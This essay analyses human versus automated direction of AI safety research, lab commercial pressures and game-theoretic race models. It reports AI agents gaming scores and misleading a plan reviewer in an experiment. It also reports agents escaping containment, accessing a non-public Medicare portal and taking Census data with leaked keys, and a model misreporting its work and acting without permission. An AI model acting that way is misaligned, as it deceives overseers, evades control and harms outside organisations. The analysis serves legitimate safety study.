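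Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. Other AI systems checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and compared it with the description. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score was the improvement over the untrained model, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If a method failed to improve performance on even one benchmark, its combined score was zero. The agents shared their results and used them to choose what to try next.

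The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains mostly held up when another AI system questioned the models over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding chips, and one researcher for eight hours costs $1,200.

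Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, whereas the agents could learn from repeated attempts. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it was luck. Researchers at frontier labs might have produced stronger ideas, especially with more time. The experiment shows that many attempts with quick feedback can beat one careful proposal, but a person who could run the same 150 experiments might have done as well, though more slowly.

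In a second part of the study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the AI choose its own starting idea in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. For problems like these, letting people choose the first method seems neither to help nor to do much harm. But in both groups, people had already made the larger choices. They had picked the ten faults, checked that the benchmarks measured them, and decided which shortcuts to forbid.

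The time that human direction adds to such a project depends on when people are involved. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 150 methods, the reviews would take 75 hours, or almost two working weeks, while the agents needed at most two days for everything. If people set up the benchmarks beforehand and studied only the winning method at the end, they would not slow the search. But they would have to trust the automatic scores in between, and the agents sometimes tried to cheat. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and a second AI review confirmed the cheating. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and eight tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. None of the confirmed cheats became a reported method, but the count excludes any cheating that the monitor missed.

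Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little work, though Anthropic's full training presumably had to address many more problems than those ten.

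### Choosing which research is worth doing

Agents have done much worse at recognising good research before anyone has carried it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported a rerun with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two models scored near chance and one scored below it. Small differences between models mean little in a test of this size, but the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement had improved along with other abilities.

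*TASTE* relies on expert labels, so a model would lose points for seeing past a fashion or blind spot that the experts share. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some evidence against this explanation of the models' scores, though for research in general. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, using only literature available in 2025, and the benchmark compared these with what researchers in each area published in 2026. The models could find the topics and general methods that people later used, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on their chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed. Experts might still underrate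 an unfamiliar idea, and only carrying out the proposals could settle that.

Bad judgement is especially dangerous in safety research because the lab may never notice it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a programme in which each AI system helps to align its successor. They argue that the programme could fail even if no AI sabotages the work, because some important alignment tasks have no clear standard of success and are hard to supervise. People and AI agents can both miss an error in one of these tasks, which would leave the lab confident that a misaligned model was safe.

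### How far the pattern holds

The evidence so far suggests that a lab loses a lot of speed when it puts people into work that a computer can score, and that people still improve the quality of work that a computer can't score. The contrast between the August experiment and *TASTE* fits this conclusion, as does METR's older finding about code that passed its tests but failed human review. But there are reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

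The problems in the August experiment were quick to test as well as easy to score. An agent could try a method and see the result within about half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, so a single test would need many long runs. When experiments are this slow, human direction causes relatively less delay, even if automatic scoring is perfect. Part of the apparent advantage of automatic scoring may therefore come from short experiments.

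The boundary between the two kinds of work also moves. Only a person could once recognise deception in a transcript, but now there are benchmarks for it. The audit in the Opus 4.8 experiment used an AI system to judge open-ended conversations, which is much harder than checking an answer against a key. If researchers keep turning vague problems into tests, agents can take over more of the work without getting better at judging research. But someone has to notice a new fault before anyone can build a test for it, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults among the main ways their approach could fail. A good test can also stop being useful. When the same researchers let agents improve results on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others.

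Finally, Chen and colleagues measured whether a finished method worked, while *TASTE* measured agreement with experts about proposals. Neither measured how much faster or better a safety programme becomes when people make its decisions. The August study tested one such decision, the choice of starting idea, and found no clear difference when people made it. So a lab has good reason to let agents search freely for methods and keep people choosing the problems and checking the tests. The evidence that people should also choose between methods is much weaker.

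### The comparison nobody has made

No study has yet compared a human-directed safety programme with a fully automated one over several months. Comparing two labs would not isolate the effect of automation, because labs also differ in staff, chips and models. A better study would randomly assign perhaps twenty safety projects to human or AI direction and give each the same models, computing power and deadline. Both groups would have to switch to any new model on the same day. A third group, in which people judged only the final results, would show whether frequent human decisions are worth the delay they cause.

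The hardest part would be deciding which projects had succeeded. An automated project might produce more papers, higher scores and greater confidence while making errors that nobody detects. The organisers could address this by secretly training faults into some of the models and asking each team to find and fix them. At the end, they would count the remaining faults and check how confident each team was that it had found them all. They would also need to test the finished methods on later, larger models, since methods that work on today's models may fail on larger ones.

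The study would have to last long enough for early mistakes to affect later work. If a team wrongly decides in the first week that a model is honest, the damage may not show until the third month, when five other results depend on that conclusion. The organisers should also record time spent waiting for people separately from time spent waiting for chips.

METR's experience with developers suggests that reviewers on the human-directed teams, if they were used to AI, would be tempted to let it make their decisions. The organisers would need to include results with known flaws to check that the reviewers were reading them. Because of chance variation, twenty long projects could reveal only a large difference. METR had more than 800 tasks and still could not tell whether AI made its new recruits faster or slower. If ten of the projects each had two full-time reviewers for six months, the reviewing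 would take about 20,000 hours and cost about $3 million at the rate Chen and colleagues paid. A frontier lab could easily afford that, but it might find it harder to spare twenty experienced safety researchers for half a year.

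## Whether slower safety research weakens a lab commercially

Customers pay a lab for its models, not its safety research. If human direction stretches a safety project from six days to five weeks, the delay alone does not reduce the lab's revenue. It affects the business only if managers let it change what they release or when.

### From a safety finding to the lab's revenue

Suppose a lab's safety researchers find that a new model lies about work it hasn't done. Managers can release the model anyway, hold it back or retrain it. Their choice determines when customers get the model and how good it is. If the lab's models fall behind a rival's, some customers switch, which leaves the lab less money for chips. Some researchers may leave too, because they want to work with the strongest models. If growth slows, investors will pay less for the lab's shares, so the next data centre costs more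 to finance and the next model may be delayed further.

Lost revenue could start a downward spiral, in which the lab buys fewer chips, its research slows, and it loses more revenue, but some of these steps weaken the effect. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a lab with 10% fewer chips would do research only about 5% more slowly, and its losses would grow with each cycle only if that slowdown reduced its revenue by more than 10%. That might happen if customers wanted only the best model, but is less likely if most are content with a good one. Parrack was comparing a leading American lab with a Chinese one, so the estimate is only a rough guide to competition between American labs.

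### Whether releases wait for the research

Suppose a lab can build a new model every three months, but its people need four months to study each one. Even if they start on early versions while the model trains, they finish the first study a month after the first model is ready and the second study two months after the second model, and the delay grows by another month with each model after that. A rival that has automated its safety research releases a model every three months without a backlog.

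| | Releases don't wait | Releases wait |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth model goes on sale | Month 24 | Month 32 |
| People finish studying it | Month 32 | Month 32 |
| Result | Safety research runs 8 months behind the lab's own models | The lab runs 8 months behind its rival |

If a lab releases models without waiting for its human reviewers to finish, keeping people in charge of safety research costs it little more than some salaries. It sells as many models as its rival, and customers notice no difference. But by the time reviewers understand the eighth model, people have been using it for eight months and the lab has released two more. Waiting for the reviewers would prevent anyone outside the lab from using a model they haven't finished reviewing, but it would delay releases.

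Neither problem arises if the study takes less than three months, which is most likely when people can do much of their judging while experiments run. The team could also skip some models to stay up to date, though it would then know less about when a fault first appeared.

A lab that doesn't hold releases for safety research can truthfully announce that people direct all of that research, and can cite healthy sales as proof that the policy is affordable. The policy costs it little because its business never depends on what the reviewers conclude. So when human direction costs a lab no revenue, either its safety research is keeping up or its managers aren't waiting for it. An outsider could start to tell which by asking when a safety finding last delayed or changed a release.

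A lab can make a release wait for a set of safety tests but not for open-ended research. Those tests come from earlier research, though, and if that research is slow, they will be out of date and miss newer kinds of deception, so more models will pass. Slower safety research could therefore speed up a lab's releases for a while.

Holding back releases also doesn't prevent accidents with models that a lab uses only internally. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that one of the two models OpenAI named in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. To guard against such accidents, a lab would also have to make training and internal use wait for safety findings. This would set the lab back more than a late release, because it would lose the new model's help with its own research.

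### How much of a lab's research is at stake

Labs devote a small part of their computing power to safety. The best figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. This excludes safety classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic also notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team can spend a month reading and discussing transcripts while using very few chips, so safety could take up much more than 6% of the staff and effort.

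Devoting more computing power to safety would slow a lab's other research only slightly. If Anthropic had doubled safety's share to 12%, the rest of its research would have had about 6% less computing power. On Parrack's curve, that would have slowed it by about 3%, the equivalent of losing twelve days a year. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on a slower pace, which suggests the present split is partly due to competition.

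Human direction of safety research slows 6% of the lab's research and leaves the other 94% alone, unless releases depend on the safety work. In that case, delays in that work can hold up everything else.

### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is researchers' term for the performance or speed that a developer gives up for safety. A model that refuses some requests is less useful to the people who make those requests, and monitoring an agent's every action uses computing power. Having humans direct safety research mainly makes the research slower.

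Safety work sometimes helps a lab commercially, because it makes the product better. In 2022 OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. The training made the model slightly worse at some standard language tests, but people preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original with 175 billion.

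A more recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for The Wall Street Journal, that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. A company that lets an agent edit its accounts would care about both faults, whatever it thinks about AI safety in general. In such cases, slow safety research directly hurts a lab commercially, because a rival may fix the faults first.

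Other safety work brings in no sales, because buyers won't notice a fault that shows up in one conversation in a million or only in models stronger than any now on the market. Human judgement probably matters most for this work, since agents do best on common faults that benchmarks measure. A lab under commercial pressure could therefore automate the profitable safety work and neglect the rest. It would understand the rarer faults in the models it sells less and less, even as the models' general behaviour improved each year.

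### What OpenAI's setbacks cost in 2026

Moving fast can also hurt a lab commercially. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident was the first of several setbacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, set out the company's plans to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. The company wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling."

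A month later, on September 20, an agent escaped again during a test of how well it could search for information. It reached a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the gap and attacked its own system to look for others. Kahn concluded that the August improvements had not been enough.

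On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The timing was awkward because the company's annual developer conference began the next day. Parrack writes that OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. The agents had got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics and had used access keys they found online to take data from the US Census Bureau.

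Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The cancellation may have caused only a month or two of that delay, because outside testers were using the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Idle chips also cost money. According to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, two weeks with every chip idle would waste about $1.5 billion. OpenAI's pauses must have cost proportionately less, since they covered only part of its work and a lab can use idle research chips to serve paying customers.

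Parrack argues that, because of these setbacks, a steadier pace might be no slower than a sprint, and could even be faster. If a sprinting lab lost six weeks a year to setbacks, a lab that avoided them could take 13% longer over everything else and still keep up. Human direction can cause much longer delays than that. In the earlier examples, it made safety projects take 1.3 times as long when experiments were slow and 5.9 times as long when agents could speed up everything except the human part. If releases wait for projects like these, avoiding six weeks of setbacks would make up for less than half of the delay in the mild case and almost none in the severe one. Parrack's argument would be stronger if accidents became more damaging as models improved, which seems plausible.

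It is also unclear whether human-directed safety research would have prevented the setbacks. People were already in charge at OpenAI, and the September escape came from a hole in the network controls that an automated team might have found sooner. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example for supporters of human judgement, because researchers raised concerns during internal testing and the company acted on them. But that release waited for safety findings, so the launch was lost partly because of caution. Haste may have caused the faults, though nothing OpenAI has said establishes that.

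A lab bears only part of the harm from its accidents. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack, and more than 100 organisations had to read OpenAI's notices and work out what the agents had done. Haste could therefore be profitable for the lab even if it does society more harm than good.

### Investors, chips and customers

Labs feel pressure to keep moving partly because of money they have already spent or promised. You found that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At Anthropic's rate, the bill rises by 41% in three months. A lab can't easily stop that growth when a safety study runs late, because it must arrange chips and data centres well before it needs them. If a three-month delay held revenue flat, the lab would have to raise the extra 41% elsewhere, most likely from investors.

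Those investors expect a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to establish market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an EconoTimes article republished from The Conversation. The article argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. American regulators later grounded the plane for twenty months, so Boeing's haste also hurt its business. Its managers chose to hurry anyway, presumably because losing sales to Airbus seemed more certain and immediate than a crash.

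How much a delay costs depends on how fast customers leave. If 1% of a lab's revenue moves to a rival in each month that the lab trails, four months behind costs it about 4%. If 10% moves each month, it loses about a third. A developer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code, while a bank that has approved one supplier, signed a year's contract and trained its staff will take much longer. Customers who switch easily can also return easily, so a lab that depends on them would lose little if it were late once and then released something better, but would suffer badly if it were always behind. A lab that waits for human judges at every release is closer to being always behind.

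Investors don't always gain from speed, however. The EconoTimes article suggests that a slowdown might suit the leading labs, because it could delay stricter laws, keep smaller competitors from catching up and let overstretched companies focus on profits. Those benefits mostly require the leading labs to slow down together. A lab that slows down alone still has to match its rivals' spending on chips, and it has less to sell.

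### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom, in which each lab takes less care because the others do, but thinks a "race to the top" can counteract it. In a race to the top, labs copy each other's safety practices to attract staff, customers or good publicity. If Amodei is right, a lab that keeps humans in charge of its safety research could win back some of the business it loses by moving more slowly.

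Much of Amodei's argument relies on recruiting. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar influence. This account of how employers behave is believable, but Amodei calls the practice only "X" and names no company that changed.

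In one recent case, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee, without waiting for other labs. OpenAI has agreed to do the same. According to EconoTimes, the year's hacks may have forced both companies to act, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI was copying Anthropic and how much it was responding to its own accidents.

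Whether human-directed safety research would spread this way depends on who can tell which labs do it. Customers can judge whether a model is honest, but not whether people or agents decided that it was. Safety researchers hear from friends which labs let them choose their own questions and which expect them to sign off on conclusions that agents have written. Many would surely prefer to make the decisions themselves. A lab that kept people in charge could therefore attract good safety staff, but it might appeal less to capabilities researchers, whose work would have to wait for the reviewers.

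A lab's reputation can also outlast the behaviour that earned it. The LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* examined the share of safety work in what labs publish and found a robust downward trend at Anthropic. It concludes that the company's reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023, but acknowledges that the trend may mean only that Anthropic now publishes more about its products. Still, if recruits respond to a reputation several years old, a lab can keep benefiting from a practice long after dropping it.

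The main objection to Amodei's strategy is that a lab has to compete hard to set an influential example. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top as well, and that its rivals follow it in both. Some acceleration might be acceptable if the practices at the "top" would make very capable AI safe, but Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate, so he thinks the world gets more speed and too little safety in return.

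Amodei answers that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do things he appreciates, but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. Much of the dispute depends on how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, which neither of them can show.

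Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that a lab can set an example without being first. Amodei says only that the effect is weaker, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to fight for the lead. If they are right, a lab that makes its releases wait for human judges could slip to second place and still influence the others. Its rivals would also have less pressure to catch up. But if two or three other labs are almost as strong, they will keep racing each other, and the field will move nearly as fast as before.

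## Models of a race in which labs choose how much oversight to keep

When two or three labs are almost equally strong, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Game theory studies such choices. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no lab could do better by changing only its own policy, which is close to what makes a policy stable. Researchers use race models to find the equilibria that exist when a lab can gain speed by taking less care. Human reviewers appear in few of these models, but most include some measure of caution that can stand for human direction.

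### Racing to the Precipice

The standard model is only a few lines long. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first.
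4. The AI succeeds with probability s, using the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e is "enmity". At 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose s measures how far people direct a lab's safety research, from 0, where AI does everything, to 1, where people make every important choice. (In the bottleneck formula, s was the speed of AI.) Then µ measures how much talent and chips matter compared with the speed a lab gains by automating. While AI is only a few times faster than people, or slow experiments hold every lab back, human direction slows a lab only slightly, so µ is high. As AI gets faster, µ falls. A lower µ means more risk in every version of the model, and when µ is close to 0, all the teams abandon their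 precautions.

In one example, two labs know each other's capabilities, 0.9 for lab A and 0.5 for lab B, and their enmity is 0.5. Lab A wants to be as safe as it can without tempting B to overtake. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.1. To beat that, B would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, giving it about a 40% chance of success, worth 0.4. If B lets A win, A succeeds 80% of the time and B gets half the value of a victory, which is also worth 0.4. B has nothing to gain by overtaking, so A can stay at 0.8. If A chose 0.9, B could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.5, which would be worth more to B than the 0.45 it would get by letting A win.

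In general, the leader can keep a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap in capability. This means B's capability affects how careful A can be, even though B never builds anything. If B had been only 0.1 behind, A could have kept a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would have been 80%.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

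| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

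Lower enmity never reduces safety in this model, and labs could lower it by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such sharing to the model and finds that an early agreement can in theory guarantee full safety and leave every firm better off. In the example with a gap of 0.1, promising the loser a fifth of the winner's prize raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. The firms gain most from such a deal when the race is most dangerous.

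Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, and it usually wouldn't, so the cut isn't worth the risk. But a team that knows it is narrowly behind can work out exactly how much safety to cut to win, and the leader has to cut first to stop it. The race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability. Whether they also know their rivals' capability matters less, and when enmity and µ are both low, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. The result also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. If a small advantage only improves a team's odds, publication can help, because teams that discover they are far apart have less reason to rush.

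### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a simplified case, two equal labs can each either keep people in charge of safety research or automate it fully. An AI built under human direction turns out safe 90% of the time, and a lab that automates beats one that doesn't 75% of the time. With enmity at 1, a lab cares only about its chance of being the one that builds a safe AI. The table shows that chance for three beliefs about how often full automation produces a safe AI.

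| | Automation succeeds 80% of the time | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep people in charge | 45% each | 45% each | 45% each |
| Only one automates: its own chance | 60% | 37.5% | 22.5% |
| Only one automates: the other lab's chance | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Both automate | 40% each | 25% each | 15% each |

If automation succeeds 80% of the time, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by automating, whatever the other does, but both then end up with 40% instead of the 45% they would get if both kept people in charge. At 50%, each lab does best by copying its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both keep people in charge and a worse one in which both automate. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. At 30%, a lab does better by keeping people in charge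 even if its rival automates.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on how dangerous full automation is, or how dangerous the labs believe it is. Two labs with the same commercial incentives could disagree about which game they are in because one trusts its AI judges more.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They note that the case for racing assumes superintelligence would overwhelm any military. If so, rivals might attack a project before it was finished, losing control of the superintelligence would threaten the country that built it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow that country's government. A state that cares most about survival would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected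 others to.

In the illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low, but it is very sensitive to the payoffs. In the two-lab example, a lab that believes automation succeeds half the time needs to be 25% confident that its rival will hold back. If its estimate of success rises to 58%, it needs to be 81% confident.

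Katzke and Futerman also give the case of a country that thinks its own project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. The country goes ahead because it expects a 20% chance that its rival will otherwise build the technology, which it considers as bad as a disaster.

The argument fits labs less well than states. A catastrophe could destroy a state and its population, while a company's shareholders can lose only what they have invested. But most people who run companies would rather not cause a catastrophe. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, and replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this as a sign that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did, which is the preference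 of a player in a stag hunt. The executives' answers are weak evidence, since an executive loses nothing by endorsing a pause that isn't about to happen. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, goes further, arguing that racing isn't in the racers' own interest, because its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

For labs, the more practical question is how to change the payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make cooperation likelier, and all but trust correspond to a number in the two-lab table:

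| Condition | What it means for two labs |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each is confident that the other will keep people in charge |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both keep people in charge |
| Low exposure | A lab loses little if it keeps people in charge and its rival automates |
| Low advantage | A lab gains little if it automates and its rival doesn't |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both automate |

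Slow experiments and chip shortages limit how far an automated lab can pull ahead, which reduces both exposure and advantage. Accidents make the shared downside more visible, as the Hugging Face attack did.

### Copying the winners

Labs may not reason this carefully. In evolutionary models, companies copy whichever strategy has earned the most. Han and co-authors use this approach in *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). In each round, teams choose whether to follow safety precautions. Teams that ignore them move faster and win a larger share of the market, but each omission makes a later disaster more likely, and customers may find out and refuse to buy. If one of three companies ignores safety and moves 1.5 times as fast as the others, it takes 43% of the market in that round instead of a third. A 22% chance of being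 found out would cancel that gain if the precautions cost nothing.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a laboratory version of such a race, originally by Domingos and Han. A safe move takes a company one step forward, an unsafe one takes it a step and a half, and the race ends after a number of rounds that the players don't know. Unlike in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk falls only on the company that took it. For a game of this type, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what happens when companies are either always safe or always unsafe:

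| Chance that a company that is always unsafe loses everything | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 51.5% | Both unsafe |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both safe or both unsafe |
| Above 92.1% | Both safe |

In the middle range of risk, when companies copy one another, the outcome depends on how many of them start with safe development. Under the published payoffs, safe development spreads at a risk of 70% if more than about 40% of companies already practise it. At a risk of 60%, the threshold rises to about 68%. A few careful labs could therefore tip an industry towards human direction or have no lasting effect, depending on how risky automation is. Imitation could also work too slowly for three or four labs that change their methods every few months.

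In that study, players were more likely to develop unsafely when they were behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* found that language models playing this kind of game chose more extreme policies than people did. This difference would matter if a lab asked its AI how much oversight to keep.

### When a rival catches up

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller gap between the leader and its competitors always makes the leader less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the effect of a smaller gap depends on how hostile the competitors are. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time, and each can either use it early, while it is still dangerous, or wait.

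If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the lagging state doesn't use the dangerous technology until it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk. But if they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly capable, it will gamble on an unsafe version because it sees no other way to win. Closing the gap then lowers the risk, because the lagging state has less reason to gamble once it catches up.

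Commercial labs probably belong in the moderate case, since losing a year's sales to Anthropic wouldn't be a catastrophe for OpenAI. In that case, a leading lab that slows down so people can judge its research would make the field more dangerous by letting its rivals catch up. This is a real objection to slowing down alone, but it is weaker if the lab already has two equally strong rivals, because then it has no lead to lose.

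Stafford and colleagues also describe risk compensation. Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because competitors who had been holding back decide to use it. Good automated safety research could have this effect if it made labs comfortable enough to remove the people who had been slowing them down.

### Races in which AI speeds up research

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between the automation of machine learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capabilities research, which gets faster as the models improve. Safety research gets a fixed share and builds up knowledge over time, so delay can make each later model safer.

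In the main example of Gan's model, a lab that takes one month longer than its rivals loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff, with 0.25% coming from the wait for the reward and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the market. If all three labs took an extra month together, their odds would not change and each would lose only the 0.25%. The world would also gain three times as much safety, because three labs would be taking more care instead of one. A lab that delays alone therefore loses eleven times as much for a third of the safety gain, so the safety benefit per lab has to be 33 times as large for it to accept a month's delay alone as for it to accept a joint one.

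In this example, racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the importance of winning until the labs raced at that speed, so neither figure is a finding. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the safety benefit has to be only about 7 times as large.

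If one lab alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% of computing power and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is useful, but it is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that one firm can slow its rivals if it can convincingly commit to more caution. In Gan's model, however, when the labs are level and one slows down a little, the others slow down too only if the prize for leading is large compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it leads. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

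Under their main assumptions, both models predict more haste as the number of labs grows. In Gan's model, labs also speed up when safety research improves. If a month of safety research taught them 25% more, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old pace, but because labs would race faster, it would fall only to 66%. If all labs published every capabilities finding immediately, they would slow to the common pace without any rule, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some of the race would remain.

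Gan holds safety research fixed, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let its speed affect what the firms do. Two firms choose how fast to develop, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead, at a rate λ, there are three possibilities:

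- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

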